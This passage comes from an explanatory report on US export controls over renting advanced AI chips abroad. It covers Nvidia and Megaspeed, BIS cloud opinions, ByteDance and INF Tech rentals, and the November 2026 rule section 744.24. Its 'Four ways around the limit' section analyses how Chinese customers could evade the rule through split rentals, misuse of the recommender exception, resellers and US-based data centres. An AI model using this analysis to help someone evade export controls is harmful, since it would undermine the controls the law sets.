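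A chip designer may well have better records than it publishes, since it can add up orders across all the server makers. In Megaspeed's case, journalists found most of the warning signs using customs data, company records and a visit to an office. Nvidia could have done the same before it made Megaspeed a Cloud Partner. Across the smuggling cases, Grunewald sees a pattern of little-known companies ordering and receiving far more chips than they have an obvious use for.

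Nvidia argues that a manufacturer does not have the powers of a police force. In his Senate statement, Huang wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for companies and the government to share information. Nvidia cannot search a warehouse without the owner's permission, demand bank records or question a director in Shanghai. It is also allowed to rely on what customers say unless there are red flags.

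The government's record helps Nvidia here. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, with powers that no company has, but did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed more than a year before that, even on Teter's later date. At Teter's interview, John Moolenaar, one of the chairmen, asked why Nvidia had stopped selling to a company that was not on the list. One fair answer is that the list was never meant to replace a seller's own judgement, but this also weakens any claim that Nvidia could keep selling until the government told it to stop.

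Nvidia's defence is much more convincing for a distributor's customer with ten servers than for Megaspeed. No chip designer can follow every machine through several resales. But a customer that spends $4.6 billion in about two years justifies a proper investigation of its owners, lenders and buildings, which would cost little compared with the profit on those sales. Nvidia's internal files should show whether it carried out such an investigation and what it found, including who approved Megaspeed's Cloud Partner status and whether anyone asked about 7Road. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

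The Bureau of Industry and Security has since settled part of the argument for future sales with a November 2026 rule that requires chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. For many of Megaspeed's servers, however, the exporter would have been Inspur's American subsidiary rather than Nvidia.

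## Renting chips outside China before November 2026

Alibaba could rent chips from Megaspeed that it could not have bought without a US licence. Under export law, the licence requirement depended on who received the hardware, and a customer who used a computer over the internet did not count as receiving it. BIS had taken that position in 2009, long before anyone trained a large AI model on rented chips.

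### The 2009 and 2014 opinions

In January 2009, BIS responded to an inquiry by saying that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover the service of letting customers store data or run programs on remote computers (BIS, 2009). It reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. If the provider also sent the customer controlled software, or unpublished technical instructions for using the machines, that would be an export.

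Two further answers made it easier to serve foreign customers. When a customer downloads results, the provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. The provider also does not have to ask about the customer's nationality, because the service itself is outside the EAR.

BIS warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. The person asking had described a provider that could not see what its customers were running and that assigned each job to whatever machines were free. A Chinese developer renting hundreds of server racks for its exclusive use is a rather different customer, but the main answer would probably have been the same, because the racks still stay where they are.

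Even in 2009, BIS could restrict remote use of a computer by attaching a condition to the hardware's export, although it did not regulate the rental itself. Some computers had left the United States under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. BIS said the bar still applied after a cloud provider acquired such a computer, except where nobody could tell which machine a user was on.

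The second opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), applied the same reasoning to software. A foreign customer who runs a program on an American server sends data in and gets processed data back. BIS wrote that this might export some technology but does not export the program. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that the customer uses the program just as if it were on their own hard drive. A developer training a model likewise gets the same model whether the chips are in the next room or in Malaysia.

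### The limits that did apply

The 2009 opinion did not permit every rental, because a US person, including an American company, still needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. In May 2025 BIS warned that training AI models for Chinese companies could need a licence on similar grounds, including military intelligence. But these limits depended on what the provider knew, and a provider that did not look at its customers' work would seldom learn much about it.

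The ultimate-parent rule of November 2023 was a firmer barrier, but its status later became unclear. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement from its own section into the new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then decided not to enforce. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could therefore argue that BIS was not enforcing the older requirement either.

BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the ultimate-parent requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never suspended the requirement. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance covered both the chips and servers containing them.

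The guidance did not, however, require "bona fide" data centre operators who otherwise followed the EAR to stop using or servicing their chips, at least until further notice. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, takes this to include data centres that may have received chips without a required licence. If that is right, some Chinese-owned sites could keep running servers they should not have been able to buy.

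China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of abusing export controls. Trade lawyers expected a smaller effect than the protest implied, because overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies had already been unable to buy the chips freely, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

### A tenant and a landlord in Johor

Suppose that early in 2025 a software company in Hangzhou wants to use 1,024 H100s (128 servers) in the Malaysian state of Johor. This hypothetical company has a Malaysian subsidiary with an office, local staff and money in the bank.

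If the subsidiary orders the servers, the seller first checks the destination. Exports to Malaysia do not need a licence. The seller then checks the buyer and finds that its parent is in Hangzhou. The sale therefore needs a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse, even though the servers would never leave Johor.

If a Malaysian data centre company with Malaysian owners orders the same 128 servers, neither the destination nor the buyer triggers a licence requirement. If the company then installs the servers and rents them all to the Hangzhou company's subsidiary, whose engineers log in to use them, nothing has been shipped to the subsidiary, so under the 2009 opinion there is no second export to license.

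Small changes to the arrangement would change the result:

| Arrangement in Johor | Licence needed before November 2026? |
|---|---|
| The subsidiary buys the servers | Yes, because its ultimate parent is in China |
| A Malaysian-owned landlord buys them and rents them to the subsidiary | Generally no |
| A landlord with a parent in Beijing buys them and rents them to a Malaysian bank | Yes, although the user is not Chinese |
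| The Malaysian-owned landlord later sells them to the subsidiary | Yes, as an in-country transfer |
| The landlord buys them knowing that the subsidiary will train a model for Chinese military intelligence | Yes, because of the end use |

In the second arrangement a Chinese company can use the chips without a licence, while in the third a bank with no connection to China cannot use them without a licence for its landlord. The rule was reasonably effective at keeping hardware out of Chinese companies' possession, but it did much less to limit the computing power available to them.

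The distinction between landlord and tenant was less clear than the table suggests. The EAR define an end-user as the person who receives and ultimately uses an item, but here the landlord receives the servers and the tenant uses them. The May 2026 guidance applies to chips that are "for" Chinese-headquartered companies. If a landlord orders 128 servers because one Chinese customer has already agreed to rent them all, BIS could argue that they are for that customer. The landlord could reply that the customer never receives the servers and that BIS had said for seventeen years that computing power was a service. Wiley agrees with the landlord, writing that before November 2026 the controls did not bar data centres from giving such access.

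### ByteDance in Malaysia

The largest rental on record outside Megaspeed involves ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. On 12 March 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. The Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, described a plan, so it is unclear from the report how many of the chips Aolani installed.

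The chips come in 500 racks of 72. Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, would supply them, Aolani would own and operate them, and ByteDance would pay to use them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. ByteDance reportedly wanted the computing power to do AI research outside China and serve customers worldwide. Tom's Hardware reports that it was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

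In racks of this type each chip performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for the H100. The cluster would therefore supply:

36,000 × 5,000 / 1,979 ≈ 91,000 H100-equivalents

That is about two-fifths of the computing power in all the H20s that China imported up to April 2025, from a single rental.

Aolani had already been renting H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, and was one of Nvidia's top-tier cloud partners. Nvidia did not object to the new cluster. Its spokesman said the export rules, by design, "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries". Aolani said it followed all the export rules, and that its customers neither owned the chips nor had any claim on them.

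Aolani's reply deals with ownership, the main legal issue, but not with who was paying. The new equipment would cost more than $2.5 billion, and Aolani had about $100 million worth. A company can hardly expand its equipment twenty-five-fold without a very large loan, a rich investor or a customer who pays in advance. If ByteDance provided or guaranteed the money, Aolani could still be the genuine owner, but ByteDance would carry much of an owner's normal risk. Alibaba's loan to Megaspeed raises the same difficulty. The contracts would help to settle it, especially the terms on who gets the servers if Aolani cannot pay its debts.

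Even if everything was lawful, a customer as well known as ByteDance raised a red flag under the May 2025 guidance. Aivres would have needed some reason to believe that the models would not be used for weapons programmes or military intelligence.

### INF Tech in Indonesia

A smaller deal in Jakarta is better documented, because the Journal traced the hardware from Nvidia to the user. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, which put them into 32 racks and sold the racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. The racks held about 2,300 chips, or some 5,800 H100-equivalents. Indosat's customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care.

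Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* dates the sale to mid-2024 and reports that Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres, the supplier, had lined up INF Tech to rent them. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, and people familiar with the talks said university representatives were also involved.

Inspur, the Chinese server maker that the US government put on the Entity List in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's report on a Wall Street Journal investigation that claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia chips reached their user. Aivres is based in the United States and is not itself on the list, so it could keep buying from Nvidia.

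Indosat kept the racks in Jakarta and INF Tech used them remotely, so PC Gamer is wrong to write that they "made their way to China". Shipping them to Shanghai would have broken US law, but lawyers considered this arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The article also mentions a worry that companies on the Entity List could use this route. A provider with no duty to ask about nationality might not notice such a company, particularly if it signed up through an affiliate with another name.

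### Should Chinese companies have been allowed to rent?

Supporters of rental can point out that a company renting out chips can cut off a customer, and that Washington can put pressure on the company by threatening its supply of new chips. Rental also makes it easier for the United States to change its policy later. When BIS introduced its licence requirement in November 2026, the rented machines were still in countries where the United States had some influence.

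This advantage depends on someone monitoring how customers use the chips, which nobody was required to do before November 2026. The person who wrote to BIS in 2008 stressed that the provider could not see what customers ran. A provider can measure how many chips an account uses and for how long. These measurements are often enough to recognise a large training run, but they reveal little about what the model is for. The provider also has a financial reason not to look. If ByteDance rented all 36,000 chips, Aolani would lose most of its business by closing the account.

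In June 2026, two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, proposed the Cloud Security Act to make monitoring easier. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said companies needed "legal clarity" to do so. The sponsors focused on US-based providers, so the bill would probably do little about a landlord in Johor. Providers could also choose not to report a customer they wanted to keep.

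Closing an account is a weak threat against a developer that has finished training a model, because the developer can download the model's weights to China. The threat is much stronger against a customer that rents chips to run a model for its users, because the service stops when the customer loses access. ByteDance reportedly planned to do both. An approach that treated training and running models differently might have kept much of the leverage. The May 2025 policy statement made that distinction, but only for weapons and intelligence work.

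A $2.5 billion cluster is also a large sale for Nvidia and its server makers, and American companies can spend the profit on better chips. If Chinese developers could not rent Nvidia's chips, some would turn to Chinese ones, as industry had warned when the controls began. But if other customers are waiting for the same chips, American suppliers gain less than the price of the cluster, because Nvidia would have sold the chips anyway. In that case, renting to ByteDance mainly affected who got to use them.

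Opponents of rental argue that it gives Chinese developers what the controls are meant to deny them. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, said in the House debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Michael Baumgartner, another Republican, said Chinese users might use rented chips for purposes such as surveillance, automated cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

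The existing end-use rules already covered some of Baumgartner's examples, at least where the provider knew about the end use. They are harder to apply to general-purpose models. Washington argues that China's army can use what civilian companies develop. That argument applies equally to a model that a civilian company trains in Malaysia, and if it is wrong, the case for stopping the same company from buying chips is weaker too. A strict rule on purchases is therefore hard to defend alongside a permissive one on rentals, unless providers actually monitor their customers.

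### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered regulating remote access to chips. Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in the House in April 2025. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the EAR, to let the government control remote access as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

The bill, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The use counts only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Secretary would therefore decide which rentals to restrict, and could leave most of them alone. The Commerce Department would also have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules and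 their likely economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval.

The definition refers to any "foreign person", although Baumgartner told the House that it was limited to people from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A future Secretary could use it against a customer in France, though nobody in the debate proposed that. The definition also includes access on a "negligent" basis, which might worry cloud providers, but the bill states that it does not lower the standard of intent for criminal liability.

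The bill had support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In the debate, Gabe Amo, a Democrat from Rhode Island, criticised President Trump for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, which he said had left "no clear or consistent safeguards" against remote access. He had a point about clarity, but some safeguards remained, because the ultimate-parent rule and the restrictions on weapons and military intelligence were still in force.

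The Senate has been slower. Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced a companion bill on 17 December 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House bill went to the same committee and was still there in August 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup. Neither version has become law. In its November 2026 rule, BIS instead restricts rentals through its existing powers over hardware.

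## The November 2026 US rule on remote access

In November 2026 the United States ended Chinese companies' general freedom to rent advanced AI chips abroad. The Commerce Department released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. BIS had been examining such rentals since at least August, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The rule is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the public comments on it. Comments close on 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

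Section 744.24, a new part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires a licence to send most advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them.

### How section 744.24 works

The rule's licence requirement applies to the hardware, though AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) simplifies the rule as treating remote access as an export. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer chips if it has "knowledge" that they will be used in a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Below that level, renting is still generally allowed. Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS has narrowed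 its earlier position on cloud computing without fully reversing it.

A customer counts towards the threshold if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The section covers almost everything classified under 3A090, including servers that contain 3A090 chips and the related software and technology. Morrison Foerster lists one exclusion, high-bandwidth memory, which is the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip.

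Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. Suppose a server maker sells 200 H100 servers to a landlord in Johor. If the landlord has said that a Hangzhou company will rent them all, the server maker has knowledge. If the landlord says it has no customers yet but a Chinese internet company is paying for the servers, the server maker may be aware of a "high probability" that a Chinese company will use them, which also counts as knowledge. If the landlord honestly plans to serve Malaysian banks and finds a Chinese customer a year later, the server maker has done nothing wrong, but the landlord now needs a licence.

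Foreign-made goods are normally exempt from the EAR if controlled US parts make up only a small share of their value. Under section 744.24, BIS also denies this exemption to a supplier who knows about the prohibited use, even if the American chips are part of a larger foreign system. This probably makes little difference for ordinary AI servers, because the chips account for most of the price.

BIS reviews applications case by case, so it has not ruled out large rentals to Chinese companies. At least on paper, it is more open to these rentals than to sales of the most powerful chips to the same companies, which it reviews with a presumption of denial.

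### The threshold in chips and megawatts

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold corresponds to:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Ninety-four servers with eight H100s each stay just below the threshold, and adding a ninety-fifth exceeds it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast, so reaching the threshold takes far fewer. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second in an eight-chip server and about 5,000 trillion in the 72-chip racks that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia. The power figures below assume, as before, that an H100 server uses 10 kilowatts and a B200 server 14 kilowatts. For the racks, they assume the same power per chip as in the B200 server.

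| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 0.95 MW |
| B200 in eight-chip servers | 36,000 | 333 | 0.58 MW |
| B200 in 72-chip racks | 40,000 | 300 | 0.53 MW |

In its May 2025 guidance, BIS recommended extra scrutiny for data centres that could run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers. The new threshold is between a tenth and a twentieth of that, but it counts only the computing power available to Chinese customers, whereas the older figure covers the capacity of the whole site. A 30-megawatt data centre with no Chinese customers therefore does not need a licence under section 744.24, while suppliers to a one-megawatt hall full of B200s do need one if a Chinese company rents all of it.

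The known rentals were well above the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s comes to 1.44 billion TPP, or 120 times the limit, and the 2,300 chips that INF Tech used in Jakarta come to almost eight times the limit. A fixed limit will also become stricter as chips improve. A customer using current racks passes it with the fifth rack, but would pass it with the third if the chips were twice as fast.

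TPP measures how fast chips can calculate, and the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses them. A Chinese company that rents 757 H100s for a year gets about 6.6 million chip-hours without reaching the threshold. If it rents 7,570 H100s for five weeks, it gets slightly less total computing, but its provider needs a licence. The limit therefore most restricts companies that want to train a large model quickly.

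### Linked data centres

An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading servers over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Johor and 500 more on the Indonesian island of Batam. Neither site reaches the threshold, but together they provide 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence if the sites are linked.

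The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS could count them together. It also suggests they consider keeping the computing they provide to Chinese customers separate from the rest. Operators might do this out of caution, to make their accounts easier to check, or to fit as many Chinese customers as possible under the limit.

How to count several Chinese customers in the same data centre is less clear. When BIS explains section 744.24, it refers to computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent, but elsewhere to "companies". If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s, their combined total is above the limit, though none is near it alone. The control applies to the data centre, so adding them together seems the safer reading. An operator that wants to count them separately would be wise to ask BIS first.

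### Changes of use and existing rentals

Chips that were exported lawfully can become subject to a licence requirement years later. If a data centre starts providing Chinese companies with more computing power than the threshold allows, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. This can happen without anyone moving a server, for example if a Chinese customer expands from 600 H100s to 800, or a Shenzhen company buys a Malaysian start-up that already rents 1,000. An operator that checked both customers when they signed up would have to check them again.

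Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so whether they can continue also depends on how quickly BIS processes applications.

A data centre that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". This is a slightly odd penalty for operating without a required licence. One explanation is that the chips stay where they are and the same customer keeps using them, so nothing happens that would normally count as an export or transfer. BIS can still threaten the operator's supply of new chips, which matters a lot to a growing cloud provider but much less to an owner that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

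Separately, shipments already on their way on 19 November can qualify for a 30-day grace period.

### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. It reasoned that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption applies only if the access is used exclusively for such a system, and it carries reporting duties, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

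The exception could be very valuable to ByteDance, since recommending videos is central to its business. The company could rent thousands of chips for TikTok's recommendations without a licence under section 744.24. But the exception would not cover using those chips for AI research, one of the reported purposes of ByteDance's Malaysian cluster.

### Licences for five more countries

The second licence requirement depends on where the chips are going. BIS now requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold does not apply, so a supplier generally needs a licence to provide a Malaysian bank with even one H100 server.

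The requirement does not cover chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the supplier files reports. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without this licence, but it still needs a licence under section 744.24 if it plans to rent too much of the site to Chinese customers.

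The hypothetical Hangzhou software company from the last section wanted 1,024 H100s in Johor, or about 16.2 million TPP. Under the new rule, the result depends on the landlord as well as the tenant:

| Who buys the chips, and for whom | Licence because of the country? | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian landlord in Johor, 1,024 H100s for the Hangzhou company | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian landlord in Johor, 1,024 H100s for a Malaysian bank | Yes | No |
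| American-owned landlord in Johor, 1,024 H100s for the Hangzhou company | No, if the supplier files reports | Yes |
| American-owned landlord in Johor, 700 H100s for the Hangzhou company, with no other Chinese customers | No, if the supplier files reports | No |
| French landlord in Paris, 1,024 H100s for the Hangzhou company | No | Yes |

The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, who have to wait for BIS. It also gives smugglers a reason to find an American parent company. Alan Hao Hsu's company was American, and he told Lenovo that his end user was too. A supplier would need to check that a parent company in Texas is a real business and that nobody in China controls it. The monthly reports should at least give BIS a list of deliveries to inspect.

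Four of the five countries are in Southeast Asia, where Megaspeed operated and where the servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went before China. The fifth is Brazil, which was not involved in any of the cases described so far. C4ADS also found shipments through India, which is not on the list. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Konstantin Pilz, founder of the research initiative Center for Technology and Statecraft, expects smugglers to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe (Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*).

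BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. It said it would consider restricting imports, adding licence requirements, lowering the country's status in the export control system, and placing the companies involved on the Entity List.

### What companies have to find out

The May 2025 guidance was voluntary, but data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must now carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China, another D:5 country or Macau. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that overseas data centres serving companies from these countries must identify their end users.

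The duty to investigate is wider than the licence requirement. A Singapore company 20 per cent owned by a Chinese investor would not normally have a Chinese ultimate parent. Its supplier still has to find out about the investor, and should then ask whether the investor has more influence than a 20 per cent stake would normally give it. Alibaba's loan to Megaspeed would raise the same question, since a lender can sometimes control a company without owning any of it.

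Much of a data-centre operator's compliance work is record-keeping. The operator has to know where each customer is based, how many chips the customer can use across all linked sites, and whether the customer is allowed to rent them to others. The new section gives operators a legal reason to ask, which may help with customers who previously refused to answer. But customers can still lie about their owners, and an operator that earns most of its money from one tenant has little incentive to question that tenant's answers.

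The rule also tightens the checks on orders for new chips. Factories already had to presume that certain advanced processors were controlled AI chips unless they had grounds to conclude otherwise. BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer or its parent company is based in a country to which AI chip exports require a licence. Without this change, a company that could not buy or rent Nvidia's chips might have had a foreign factory make chips that it designed itself.

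### Four ways around the limit

A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers. It would have 3,500 chips, or 55 million TPP, but each provider would supply only 11 million. If the providers' data centres are not linked, section 744.24 does not appear to require a licence. The customer could link the sites itself by running software that divides the work among them, and BIS might argue that this makes them a single whole. But each provider might not know that the customer was renting from the other four. The best evidence of those rentals would be in the customer's accounts or its bank's records.

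Splitting up the chips like this is inconvenient for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the connections between distant sites are slow. It is much less of a problem for running a finished model for the public, because a small group of chips can answer each request on its own, so a developer can spread its users over many sites. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond to the rule by training their models in China and running them abroad. BIS meant to cover both activities, but developers can avoid the threshold more easily when running models than when training them.

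A customer could also use a recommender cluster for other work. Suppose ByteDance rents 2,000 B200s to recommend videos, then uses 400 of them at night to train a language model. The access is no longer exclusively for a recommender system, so at least those 400 chips should fall outside the exception. At 36,000 TPP each, those 400 alone exceed the limit. BIS could also argue that the whole cluster has lost the exception. The change would require a licence, but the provider might not notice it. Companies also train recommender systems, sometimes with methods similar to those for language models, so electricity use and network traffic may look much the same. To tell the difference, the provider would have to inspect the software or get access to the customer's job records. ByteDance's engineers would know, and a false report to BIS could expose the company to penalties.

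The rule covers resellers more clearly. If a Malaysian landlord rents 2,000 H100s to a Singapore reseller, which rents them to an AI company in Hangzhou, the landlord is providing access indirectly, which BIS expressly included. But the landlord needs a licence only if it has knowledge of the real user, and the reseller may have good reason to hide who that is. The landlord could check where the logins come from, although a user can disguise that. It could also refuse to rent to resellers that won't name their customers.

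If the reseller lies successfully, it may be the only company outside China that knows enough to need a licence. However, the requirement applies to people who export, reexport or transfer the servers, and the reseller only rents them. BIS could try to treat the reseller as the "other party making the transfer". It will probably have to decide whether a company can transfer a server that it never possesses.

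The remaining gap, which is the largest, is that a Chinese company can rent chips inside the United States without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24. The rental is neither an export, because the chips never leave the country, nor an in-country transfer, which by definition takes place abroad. Chinese companies may even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). The older restrictions on helping weapons programmes and military intelligence still apply to American providers.

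The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that data centres in the United States account for about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips. It attributes most of that to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026. Its estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000, but even 10,000 would be about 30 times the limit that applies abroad. Some of the chips may have nothing to do with Chinese AI development. Rogelberg notes that ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's American business, which presumably needs a lot of computing power.

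American cloud companies know who rents their chips, and the US government can demand their records far more easily than those of a Malaysian data-centre operator. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, suggested in May 2026 that this is why Chinese companies mostly prefer to rent chips in other countries. If it is right, the gap may be less useful to a developer that wants to hide its work than to a large company willing to operate openly. Closing it would probably take a new law such as the Remote Access Security Act, which would allow controls on remote use even when nothing is exported.

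Even a law like that might not affect Chinese models that other companies run. Moonshot publishes its Kimi models for anyone to download, so a cloud provider in Ohio or Paris can offer them on its own Nvidia chips. The computing power then goes to the provider's customers, who need not be Chinese. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps these models spread. The new threshold would be relevant only if the provider were running the model for Moonshot, for instance under a contract to serve Moonshot's users.

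### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The Commerce Department presents the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disputes that remote access circumvented them. "Remote access is not a loophole of the last policy," he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "It's a feature of the last policy." He also said there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them, which supports the case for the new rule.

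BIS describes section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls" because suppliers already needed a licence for chips "for" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had also used the word "for" in its May guidance, so the dispute over whether chips can be "for" a company that rents them from their owner continues under the new rule. If they can, suppliers may have needed licences for many of the large rentals since November 2023.

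For ordinary cloud rentals, landlords have the stronger argument because they could rely on BIS's opinions from 2009 and 2014. Giving existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence would also be strange if BIS thought they had already needed one.

BIS's argument is stronger when a single Chinese tenant was found before the purchase, especially if the tenant paid in advance. INF Tech's servers in Jakarta would be a natural test, since Indosat reportedly bought them only after its supplier had found INF Tech as the tenant. BIS would still have to explain why the supplier should have understood the rule that way when lawyers at the time considered the arrangement legal.

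### A BIS rule written elsewhere

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's advisers on security policy, had ordered and written this one. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said in Stan's article.

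Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was completing the rule and might use it to answer its critics. Both accounts may be partly right, because BIS could have drafted a version that the Treasury then took over. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just publicly blamed Commerce for acting too slowly on Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the tension between the departments and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

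The rule has the same legal force whoever drafted it, but BIS officials have to interpret it, decide on applications and answer companies' questions. If they did not choose the wording, they may find it harder to explain what the drafters meant by a linked data centre or exclusive use.

### China's response and the early effects

On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, but did not specify any. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. Both governments had reasons to be careful, because Trump had left for Asia on the day of the rule's release and expected to meet Xi Jinping there during a fragile trade truce.

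Suppliers seem to have reacted faster than either government. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by Chosun Biz, a South Korean business publication, that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Banks have paused some loans, and data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. A Malaysian operator would generally need a licence for such a sale too, unless the buyer were American-owned.

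SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. A delayed project may go ahead once it has a licence, so the eventual loss could be much smaller. Some lenders and suppliers may also have been reacting to the Megaspeed scandal, which broke in the same month.

Experts and politicians disagree about the rule's long-term effect. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands". SemiAnalysis nevertheless expects the largest Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029. That growth would be hard to reconcile with a strict rule, unless BIS grants many licences or the companies find enough capacity in the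 United States and below the threshold.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, describes a choice for Washington between bargaining with China over technology and firmly enforcing the controls on chips and computing power. Rhodium considers a middle path more likely than either. Case-by-case review allows all three, since Washington could use the same rule to permit ByteDance's Malaysian cluster during a trade truce and forbid it a few months later.

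## Singapore and Malaysia as transit countries

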